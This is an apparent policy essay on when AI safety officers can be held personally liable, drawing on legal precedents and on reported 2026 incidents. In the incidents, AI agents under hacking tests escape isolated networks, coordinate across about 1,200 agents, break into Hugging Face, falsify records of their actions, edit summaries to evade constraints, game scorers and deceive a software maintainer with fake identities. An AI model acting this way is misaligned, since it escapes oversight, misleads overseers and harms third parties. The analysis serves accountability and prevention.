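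In April 2007 the fraud department recommended closing particular outlets in Canada. It gave Haider and other managers spreadsheets on 49 of them, which accounted for about 58 per cent of the reported fraud on transfers to Canada over six months. One man owned or operated four of these outlets, which had drawn 150 fraud reports in that time, with losses of more than $300,000. He later pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud. Haider had final authority to close outlets, but he left most of the 49 open after the sales department resisted. He had also organised the work so that the analysts who reported suspicious transactions generally did not see the fraud department's figures.

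Haider settled in May 2017, paying $250,000 and accepting a three-year ban from compliance work at any money transmitter. Crowell & Moring's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017) describes the payment as apparently the largest penalty FinCEN had ever imposed on an individual.

The case concerned Haider's duty to prevent harm by running an effective programme. The government did not need to prove that he had lied to anyone or that a customer had lost money. The penalty is easy to defend because he had a specific warning, a proposed remedy and the authority to act. For the same reason, the case is a poor guide to what happens to an officer who tries hard but chooses the wrong controls. Haider settled, so no trial tested what counts as "effective".

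His position resembled that of a head of AI safety whose team recommends holding back a model while the product team insists on the launch date. If she has the final say and approves the launch, she would find it hard to blame the product team.

### Two security chiefs and what they disclosed

People who worry about personal liability for security staff often mention Joe Sullivan and Tim Brown alongside Haider. The legal cases against Sullivan and Brown were mostly about what they had hidden or misdescribed.

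Sullivan was chief security officer at Uber in 2016, when hackers took the personal details of 57 million customers and 600,000 drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating the company's data security. Sullivan treated the hack as a case for a "bug bounty", a reward that companies pay researchers for reporting security flaws, and had the hackers sign non-disclosure agreements (Courthouse News, *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up*, 2025). Uber did not tell the FTC about the hack until a year later, under a new chief executive.

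A jury convicted former Uber executive Joe Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious federal crime, failing to report it and taking active steps to conceal it. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), rejecting his challenges to the jury instructions. The case ended on 29 June 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to the court's *Order List* (2026).

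Prosecutors charged Sullivan for concealing the hack, not for failing to prevent it. If he had reported it promptly, he would have faced little risk of either charge, however weak Uber's defences had been.

Brown's case is less clear-cut. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and Brown, its senior security executive, in October 2023. Alston & Bird (2025) describe this as the SEC's first formal action against a chief information security officer. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the SEC accused Brown and the company of knowing about specific weaknesses and not telling investors. The SEC relied mainly on fraud law, but it also argued, according to *SEC Enforcement* (2025), that weak cybersecurity was a failure of internal accounting controls, the checks that companies must have on their money and assets.

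Accepting the accounting argument would have come much closer to punishing bad security itself, but a federal judge rejected it in July 2024, along with most of the other claims. He let the SEC continue with its fraud allegations about a statement on SolarWinds' website. The SEC alleged that the statement described password and access controls the company did not really have.

No court decided whether that statement was fraudulent, so other security chiefs cannot rely on the case as a ruling that Brown did nothing wrong. On 20 November 2025 the SEC agreed to drop the case with prejudice, meaning it cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision to the agency's discretion and adds that it does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Neither side admitted wrongdoing, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq.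 Brown paid nothing, but he had spent two years as a defendant in a fraud case.

### Reaching an AI safety officer today

The table applies each kind of action to the head of safety at a frontier developer incorporated in Delaware.

| Legal basis | What the accuser must prove | Must harm have followed? | Could it reach her now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | She had the power to prevent or correct the company's violation and did not | No | Only if the product falls under a law that the doctrine covers |
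| Delaware duty of oversight | She knowingly neglected her job or ignored red flags | In practice yes, a loss to the company | Yes, if she is senior enough to be an officer |
| Bank Secrecy Act | She wilfully failed in duties against money laundering | No | No, because a developer is not normally a financial institution |
| Obstruction of a federal investigation | She corruptly obstructed it, for example by hiding evidence | No | Yes |
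| Securities fraud, in an SEC suit | She deceived investors knowingly or recklessly | No | Yes |

The responsible corporate officer doctrine already covers some people who work on AI. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays is normally a medical device, which the food and drug law covers. An executive who could have stopped her company from selling an adulterated device can therefore be held liable as Park was. A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside that law.

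The responsible corporate officer doctrine might extend to AI safety in California. In *People v. Roscoe* (2008), a state appeal court used it to hold company officers personally liable for civil penalties over a leaking underground fuel tank. The attorney general could argue that SB 53, like the fuel tank law, protects public safety, and that a developer's head of safety had the power to make the company follow its framework. Her lawyers would answer that SB 53 imposes its penalties on developers. They could add that legislators included a requirement to name senior staff in SB 1047, which was vetoed, and could have done the same in SB 53. Her lawyers seem to have the better argument, but the point is untested.

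Ordinary criminal law is poorly suited to most failures to prevent harm. According to a Mondaq article on generative AI, prosecutors usually have to prove that the accused acted knowingly or wilfully, so a model's unpredictability arguably shields its developers. Even where recklessness is enough, a conviction is difficult. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. They argued that Ford's executives had known about the design flaw and preferred to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. Unpredictability would protect an AI safety officer much less if her testers had described the danger to her in writing.

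Suppose the developer's framework promises to test each model for biological-weapons risks before release, and the head of safety lets a model be released without that test. If she forgot and the model turns out to be harmless, California can fine the company, but nobody has a strong case against her under any of the laws in the table.

An officer who set aside three warnings from her testers to protect the launch date has probably acted in bad faith. Shareholders still have little to sue over until someone uses the model to help commit an attack and the company loses money as a result. Even then, the board may be able to stop their suit, as the board in Fairhurst's case did.

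Her position is worse if she misleads people about the missing test. If she tells investors buying shares that her team ran it, the SEC could accuse her of fraud even if the model never hurts anyone. If she deletes the testers' warnings to hide them from an FTC investigation into the company's testing, she could face up to 20 years in prison under a federal law against destroying records to obstruct an investigation.

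## What a responsible person can be expected to foresee

A head of safety whose testers have repeatedly warned her in writing about a danger can hardly claim that she did not foresee it. Usually she has no such warning, and a court or regulator has to decide whether a reasonable person in her position could have anticipated the harm. AI developers often cannot predict what their models will do, but whether that excuses her depends on exactly what she had to foresee.

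### The harbour fire and the open manhole

In 1951 the crew of the ship Wagon Mound carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and it drifted to a wharf where welders were working. The wharf's manager made enquiries, concluded that oil floating on water would not burn, and let the welders carry on. About two days later, hot metal set fire to cotton waste in the water. The burning waste ignited the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

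The Privy Council, a court in London that then heard appeals from Australia, decided in 1961 that the company operating the ship did not have to pay for the fire. Under an older rule, careless people had to pay for all the direct results of their carelessness. vLex's *Overseas Tankship (U.K.) Ltd v Morts Dock and Engineering Company Ltd* summarises the new test as whether the damage is of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen. Anybody could foresee that oil would foul the wharf, but the trial judge had found that the ship's operators had no reason to know that it would burn on water.

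The owners of two other ships sued over the same fire, and their case came out differently because they brought better evidence about what a ship's engineer should have known. In 1966 the Privy Council held that a competent engineer would have known of a small but real risk of fire. He had no good reason to ignore that risk, because stopping the spill would have cost nothing.

A Scottish case deals with an accident that happened in an unexpected way. In 1958 Post Office workers in Edinburgh opened a manhole, put a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it, and went for a tea break. Two boys went exploring with one of the lamps. The lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion, and the younger boy, aged eight, fell in and was severely burned. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion.

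The House of Lords reversed the lower courts in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Lord Reid explained that a known source of danger had caused the accident, and that the unforeseeable way it happened was no defence (judgment published by BAILII, an online law library). Burns were the obvious risk of leaving lit lamps where children could reach them. Lord Pearce added that demanding too much precision about what was foreseeable would be unfair to the injured person, because accidents can happen in countless ways.

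By the same reasoning, it is enough that an officer in charge of testing a hacking agent could foresee the agent escaping from the test network, even if she couldn't foresee which flaw it would use.

### How widely to describe the harm

Courts have no settled method for deciding what counts as a kind of harm. *Chapter 8 Outline answers to essay questions*, an Oxford University Press text for law students, says that the result also depends on how the kind of damage is described. In a case decided the same year as the manhole case, a worker let a lid slip into a vat of very hot liquid. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal ruled for the employer because nobody then knew that heat would make the lid react. Yet burns from splashing liquid were foreseeable, and the court could have treated the eruption as the same kind of harm. The title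 of a student case note, *A Reconciliation Problem in Remoteness*, refers to the difficulty of reconciling the two decisions.

The same difficulty arises with AI, where whether a harm is foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. Everyone at a frontier developer foresees a model doing damage, but nobody foresees several hundred agents using an undiscovered flaw to attack a particular company.

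In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) argues that courts should define foreseeable harm in broad categories when people sue developers for injuries that autonomous agents cause. Courts in some American states consider foreseeability when deciding whether the developer owed the injured person a duty, so a narrow description of the harm can end the case early. Abungu wants those courts to treat injuries from an agent's misalignment, malfunction or misuse as foreseeable. Judges would still examine the details when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether that carelessness was a close enough cause of the injury.

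His main reason is that unpredictability is partly the developers' choice. They put performance ahead of being able to understand their systems, and they give up direct control so that agents can work alone. He thinks it unfair for them to avoid liability by citing unpredictability they created.

That argument is convincing for a company, which made those choices and profits from them, but much less so for an employee. A head of safety normally doesn't choose how the company builds its models. She also can't tell what to do about a category as wide as "injury through malfunction". If she can be penalised, the kind of harm she is expected to foresee should be narrow enough to suggest a precaution. "An agent under test reaches a computer outside the test network" is narrow enough, because she can have someone check the network's connections and watch the traffic.

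Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil suit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, as Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* points out. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor, argues that being unable to predict every output does not remove responsibility for known kinds of failure, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*.

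### What makes AI hard to foresee

An officer can foresee a kind of harm only if she has some idea of what a model can do, and her information about this is poor in several ways.

What a responsible person can be expected to foresee changes quickly. On 8 May 2026 an agent in training at OpenAI tried to reach the internet through a server that supplied it with software, and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and in July agents broke into another company. Some of this progress came from agents passing information to one another, so it doesn't measure how fast the underlying models improved. It still shows how little a periodic review can guarantee, because the six-month interval between evaluations that Anthropic adopted in 2024 is more than twice as long as the time from the first failed attempt to the break-in.

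Tests can also understate what a model can do, since a poor result may mean only that the testers failed to draw out an ability. OpenAI tries to avoid this by switching off safeguards and giving models a lot of time to reason when it tests their hacking skills. But its test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a separate task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents working together reached milestones that none of them could have reached alone. An officer who had read only individual agents' scores would have underestimated the danger from a group.

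Some tests also have a ceiling. ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, and in OpenAI's evaluations no model has ever solved 198 of them. If those tasks are impossible, the highest possible score is

(898 − 198) / 898 ≈ 78 per cent

Two models that solve every solvable task in a test would get the same score even if one were a far better hacker. Once models come close to the highest achievable score, an officer can no longer learn from the test that the next model is more dangerous.

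Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of covert actions, such as a model withholding information it should have passed on. Special training reduced the rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. So an officer who saw the lower figure could not tell how much of the improvement would last outside a test.

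### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of what an officer could have foreseen, because two detailed accounts of it exist. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

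The agents worked in isolated environments without direct access to the internet. They got out through weaknesses in shared software, found login details that other people had exposed online, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

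The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that its staff noticed several signs beforehand:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
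- On 5 July, after heavy activity by agents had brought the server down, responders found that someone or something had taken control of it at administrator level. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and brought up a rebuilt server. Tests of hacking ability resumed on 7 July.

An officer could also have known that AI models in general tend to look for unintended ways to get a good score. AI researchers have long known this, and OpenAI had studied the problem for years. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. An officer who learned this could have predicted that some agents would start looking for another way.

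OpenAI and the outside investigators learned other things only afterwards. The agents escaped on 8 July through a flaw that the server software's maker had not known about. Nobody had realised how many agents were cooperating. METR also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. It found that they had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such falsifications, all of them small.

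OpenAI later also found that its training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one case an agent broke into the place where a reference program was stored, copied it and received credit for completing the task. Staff found such cases by reviewing the models' recorded reasoning. They could probably have found them earlier by searching those records, unlike the new flaw in the server software.

An escape was therefore a foreseeable kind of harm by 27 June at the latest. Staff had seen agents reach the internet and use this server to move through the network. The flaw that let agents out on 8 July was new, but the server was a known source of danger, as the lamps were in Edinburgh. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for its losses, the novelty of the flaw would be a weak defence.

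It would be harder to blame any one person. OpenAI says that leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board, or understand its significance, when the server went down. The people who repaired the server closed the holes they knew about and told its maker about the flaw, as a careful security team would. Signs also look clearer to anyone who already knows the outcome (hindsight bias). Still, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

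The important failure may have been that information did not get far enough up the organisation. As in Tony Gibson's case, whether a head of safety is at fault for not knowing about the May observations depends on whether she had set up a way for them to reach her.

### What the later disclosures add

Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes four incidents at Anthropic in which Claude models reached real systems during hacking exercises, although they had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that was installed on 15 computers.

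Between 25 and 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, ran tests in which agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Some agents created fake identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but he refused. The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access. On 21 July, before the tests began, OpenAI had announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, so testers everywhere already had some notice that agents might attack real targets.

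These disclosures weaken the idea that the July break-in was an isolated event at one careless company, and they raise the standard for everyone from then on. They do not show that anyone at OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in, because most of them came after it. An officer who lets a hacking agent run in October 2026 without anyone watching its network traffic cannot plausibly claim that an escape was unforeseeable, though she might have been able to claim that in April.

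A duty based on foreseeability becomes stricter as more incidents become known, even if its wording stays the same. This works only if companies publish what went wrong. If a developer keeps its incidents secret, officers at other organisations can more easily claim that they couldn't have foreseen similar harm, and the public is in more danger.

### Blame for not looking

In 1983 the philosopher Holly Smith examined cases in which someone does harm through ignorance they could have avoided. In one case, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its sight. He doesn't know that this is dangerous, but he would have known if he had read a recent issue of his medical journal. Smith calls this culpable ignorance. It consists of an earlier failure to learn something, which she calls the benighting act, and a later act that the person doesn't realise is wrong.

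The doctor means well when he turns on the oxygen, and he is doing what he thinks best. If he deserves blame, it must come from his earlier failure to read his journal. Smith asks whether he is then also to blame for the injury or only for not reading, and philosophers still disagree. This is again the problem of moral luck, as with Nagel's truck driver, who had not had his brakes checked.

A preventive duty can be enforced without resolving this dispute. If the law requires an officer to search for dangers before a test and she doesn't, she is in breach whether or not an agent escapes. Nobody has to decide whether she is also to blame for a harm she did not foresee.

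Michael Zimmerman, another philosopher, has raised a more serious difficulty. The doctor may not have realised that he ought to read that issue. If ignorance excuses the later act, it should also excuse the earlier failure to read, unless he knew at the time that he was doing wrong. If the same reasoning applies to each earlier failure, people seem to be to blame for ignorance only when they knowingly neglected to find something out. Such cases are rare, because most people who fail to look don't notice the failure at the time.

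Most lawyers would reject this conclusion, since negligence law holds people responsible for what they should have known. But the argument shows why it is useful to write the duty down. Once a law requires an officer to search the logs every week for signs of escape, she can't plausibly claim she didn't know she had to look.

### Duties that need no prediction

*Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025) says people already know that AI systems do badly in situations unlike their training, repeat biases in their data and confidently make things up. It argues that anyone who knows this has a duty to anticipate such failures, monitor for them and respond. It adds that when an outcome really is unforeseeable, responsibility shifts to how people respond.

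An officer could have the following duties without having to predict any particular harm:

- Search for hazards. Before a round of tests she reads the incidents that other developers have published, asks her own staff what they have seen, and has somebody try to get out of the test network.
- Monitor. She makes sure that a person or a program examines what the agents do while they are running, and that serious alarms reach somebody who can act.
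- Set stopping conditions in advance. She writes down which events will end a test, for example any unauthorised contact with the internet.
- Stop. When one of those events occurs she ends the test, or has it ended, without first working out how much harm might follow.
- Report and revise. She tells the people above her and the people running similar tests, and adds the event to the list of hazards before the test resumes.

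The stopping condition is the most valuable of these, because she chooses it before the pressure starts. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge mid-incident whether the agents' behaviour was bad enough to interrupt valuable work. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish conclusively, within 30 minutes, that one of its most severe alarms is false. The responders on 27 June had already confirmed that the activity was real, so a rule like this would have stopped the run if it had covered that alarm.

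OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and a monitor designed around one incident may not detect a different kind.

To meet the duty to stop, an officer also needs a working off-switch. OpenAI is only now developing tools that can halt every run of a given test or type of agent across the company. It would be unfair to fine an officer for stopping a test slowly if she has to ask six teams to shut down their own machines. Her duty should at first be to report that she lacks the means to stop it.

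### Setting the rules before an agent acts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue on philosophical grounds for doing much of this work in advance. Their example is a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she approves each reply, she might as well write them herself, but if she only reads monthly summaries, she will notice a breach of confidence too late. So she has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, what it may never do and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and improves the rules.

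In anticipatory oversight, the responsible person writes rules for the agent, including when she must step in while it is working. This oversight can fail at four points: she may write bad rules, the system may translate them badly, the agent may not follow them, or she may fail to inspect the results.

The failures in the Hugging Face case were mainly in compliance and inspection, rather than in the written instructions. METR reports that the instructions clearly restricted each agent to one particular flaw in its target. Agents joined the attack although they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that it was out of scope. An officer who writes careful instructions for an agent therefore also needs barriers that work when the agent ignores those instructions, and somebody has to check the results.

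Baum and colleagues also hold that the person who sets the rules is answerable for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Being answerable in this sense means owing the people affected an explanation. It is reasonable to expect this of a head of safety after an escape, and a law could require her to explain within a fixed time. Answerability would be a bad basis for a fine, because she would owe the explanation even if she had done everything right.

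### Dividing the work of prevention

One officer cannot perform all these duties for everyone involved in a test. Lemieux and Abouzeid divide responsibility for prevention among developers, the outside partners who run evaluations, operators and the platforms that agents reach. They treat this division as separate from blame and legal liability. They also include the AI system itself as a place where harm can be prevented, though it cannot hold a legal duty.

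The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1938 that people under pressure to reach a goal often find other means when they cannot reach it legitimately. The same pattern appears in the incidents involving AI agents, regardless of what happens inside the model. An agent had a task, something blocked the permitted route, and the agent took a different one. This suggests giving agents an approved way to report that a task is impossible, a precaution that is easy to overlook.

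According to OpenAI's figures, the 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of ExploitGym but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An officer could have someone remove impossible tasks from a test, or let agents give up on them without penalty, even if she could not predict what an agent might do when it failed to solve one.

The evidence behind the division is limited. Lemieux and Abouzeid studied 18 incidents that somebody had noticed and disclosed, and they do not claim to show how common such behaviour is or what causes it. But their approach assigns each precaution to someone able to take it. OpenAI's officer could not make Hugging Face users keep their passwords off the public internet, but their failure to do so would not excuse her for neglecting the choice of tasks, the design of the network or the decision to stop, all of which she could influence.

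### How hard she must look

If a responsible person has a duty to search for possible harms, she doesn't need to predict a harm, but it is unclear how much searching is enough. She can always run more tests. If an agent escapes in a way that further testing would have revealed, a prosecutor will argue that she stopped too early.

American courts sometimes approach such questions with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, which Harvard's JOLT Digest applies to the oversight of AI. A person is negligent if she omits a precaution although

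*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose another week of testing costs $2 million and an escape would cost $1 billion. The extra week is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an escape by more than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can estimate that reduction well enough to fine someone for getting it wrong.

Statistics give a slightly better answer for events that testers can count. If an agent misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing at least one case in *n* independent runs is

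1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In the UK institute's tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8 per cent of runs. At that rate, about 35 runs give testers a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, they need about 30,000 runs for the same chance, and a pilot test of a few hundred would probably miss it. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and a single agent started the main message board. These calculations assume that agents do not influence each other and that they behave the same way in the pilot as in the real test, and both assumptions can fail.

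One response to this uncertainty is the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration, an environmental agreement from 1992, states that where serious damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Applied to a test, the principle would mean that doubt about the test's safety counts against running it. Taken literally, it would stop almost everything, including the tests developers need to find out whether their models are dangerous. It works better for small, reversible decisions. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is precautionary in this limited sense, since pausing a test for a day does little harm compared with a break-in.

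The law could also judge a safety officer's search for risks against the state of the art. European product liability law lets a manufacturer avoid paying for a defect if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover it. The European Court of Justice held in 1997 that this knowledge includes the most advanced available, provided it was accessible. For an AI safety officer, the standard would cover published research, other developers' incident reports and methods that competent testers already use. She would not have to invent new testing methods. A regulator could publish a list each year of what it expects her to know.

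The weakness of this standard is that a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 Learned Hand's court considered two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. Their crews had missed the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners then supplied radios, but the court held these owners liable because the equipment was cheap and available. AI companies under pressure to release models may share a low standard of care. Public knowledge can also lag behind what one company knows. In June 2026 an officer at OpenAI could not have learned from any published paper that agents were using its server as a message board, but she could have learned it from her colleagues.

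The fairest rule would require an officer to use publicly available, affordable search methods and to follow up on what her own company's staff and records reveal. If she does both and an agent still escapes through a flaw that nobody knew about, she should not face a penalty for failing to find it. But if her staff saw agents escaping in May and she never asked them about it, she should still be held responsible for not asking, even if an agent escapes in July through a new flaw.

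## How a breach is proved

An authority that wants to penalise an officer for never asking her staff about escapes has to prove that she didn't ask. Somebody has to suspect her before the authority can start, and people outside a company can rarely see what an employee hasn't done.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks but provides no systematic way to check that they do, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. In September 2026, for example, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki that spring. Company officials knew about it and chose not to disclose it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly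 disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). OpenAI responded that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) view SB 53 more favourably in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They say the state trusts developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify developers' claims. They call the law a critical first step because it produces evidence for later policy, but conclude that California must strengthen the organisations that evaluate and assess models, and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. This is close to ARI's complaint, since a power to verify achieves little without people who can use it. They say one choice California still faces is how detailed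 frameworks should be. An investigator can prove less with a vaguer framework.

### One approval under investigation

Suppose an officer approved a test of a hacking agent, and an engineer later tells the authorities that the agent could have got out through the company's software server. An investigator enforcing a preventive duty would only have to prove that the officer breached it. A claimant in a negligence suit would also have to prove that the breach caused damage.

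The investigator needs the wording of the duty as it stood on 10 November, because companies often revise their frameworks. Anthropic revised its framework four times in the first five months of 2026. SB 53 helps because it requires a large developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The internal procedures behind a framework may have no public history, so the law should also require companies to keep dated copies of them.

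The officer's knowledge is harder to prove. An investigator can use alarms, minutes and messages to show that a warning reached her, and her replies to show that she read it. OpenAI now lets any employee flag a model's misbehaviour for investigation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Each report could give the investigator a dated warning, but he would still have to show that it reached the officer. In an American criminal case she can refuse to testify against herself, so he would have to rely on documents and colleagues. If her duty includes asking the engineers in writing about open routes, he can look for the question and the answers instead of trying to work out what she knew.

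To find out what she did, he would compare her signed approval with the log of the test. AI makes this step unusually difficult because the agents themselves may tamper with the evidence. OpenAI found 27 instances of models editing the summaries they use to continue their work, in one case to get around their normal constraints. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which nobody can alter afterwards. This would also prevent employees from changing the transcripts.

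Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that no outsider can currently confirm that a developer's transcript of a test is complete. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, whose makers publish a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the component) for each component. A developer could send the authority the hash of each test log on the day of the test. The investigator could then detect later changes to the log, but not an event that nobody recorded.

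Finally, he has to prove what a competent officer would have done. On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, one of them is to limit agents to a strict list of permitted connections and route any necessary access through a monitored gateway. An officer who left the server unmonitored on 10 November ignored advice published 25 days earlier. Nobody could fairly use the practices against an officer who approved a test in July, before they were published.

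The practices are not legally binding, but courts may still take them into account. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by reasonable practice. How much a standard helps to prove a breach depends on what it requires. Another of the ten practices is to start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. Almost any approval would meet this requirement, since approving a run implies being satisfied with the risk.

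Doubts about each point add up. An investigator who is 80 per cent sure of each of the four, and treats them as independent, should be much less sure of all of them together:

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

Courts usually consider each point that must be proved separately, which hides the difficulty of proving them all together. A duty to perform a specified act reduces this difficulty, because whoever alleges the breach only has to prove what the rule required and that the responsible person did not do it. They do not have to prove what that person knew or what her peers usually do.

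### What a safety case can show

Several of these records can be combined in a safety case, a type of argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that companies in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how engineers build one. They first draw a boundary around the system, usually enclosing the parts they control. Then they state the conditions under which they claim it is safe, assess how likely and how severe each risk is, develop precautions, and gather evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. This work begins when development starts and continues until the system goes out of use.

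For the hacking test, the main claim might be that the agent cannot reach a computer outside the test network. Three further claims could support it:

- The network has no open route to the outside. The evidence is an engineer's signed record of trying to get out that day.
- If the agent did find a route, an alarm would sound. The evidence is a drill in which somebody sent forbidden traffic and the alarm went off.
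- Someone would stop the agent in time. The evidence is a timed rehearsal of the shutdown.

If the team puts the software server outside the boundary, all three claims may look well supported even though the agent can still escape. Long warns that a boundary that is too small leaves some risks unaddressed, and one that is too large makes people deal with risks they cannot control. He also doubts that engineers know how to apply these methods to very capable AI, because they immediately run into unsolved scientific problems.

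On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for its own training runs. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases. OpenAI called these an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operation and the investigation of incidents, but not the deployment of finished models.

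The proposals on who decides are the most relevant to individuals. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of a run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

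A personal veto would make an individual's decision much easier to prove. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only give advice, so any of them can say that somebody else decided. A manager with a veto who lets a run go ahead has made her own decision, and the dated safety case shows what evidence was available to her. If the safety case included no alarm drill, an investigator can show that she let the run proceed without one, and need not work out whether the alarm would have worked. But the investigator cannot tell from the safety case whether she read it or whether its argument was sound.

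By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the conclusions of the safety review. An outsider cannot tell from that wording whether it is a lapse if the group does not review them.

A safety case can be finished while many hazards remain open. In 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet that left about 40 per cent of the hazards open, and had not told its customer so at the handover meeting. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for some 30 years.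 He named and criticised individuals at BAE, at its customer and at the firm that was supposed to check the work. An investigator would have needed only the hazard list to prove that somebody had signed it off with many hazards still open.

### Signing for a check

American company law requires executives to certify such checks personally. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Under section 302, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's controls within the previous 90 days. Section 906 requires a second certificate. An executive who knowingly signs a false one faces up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully.

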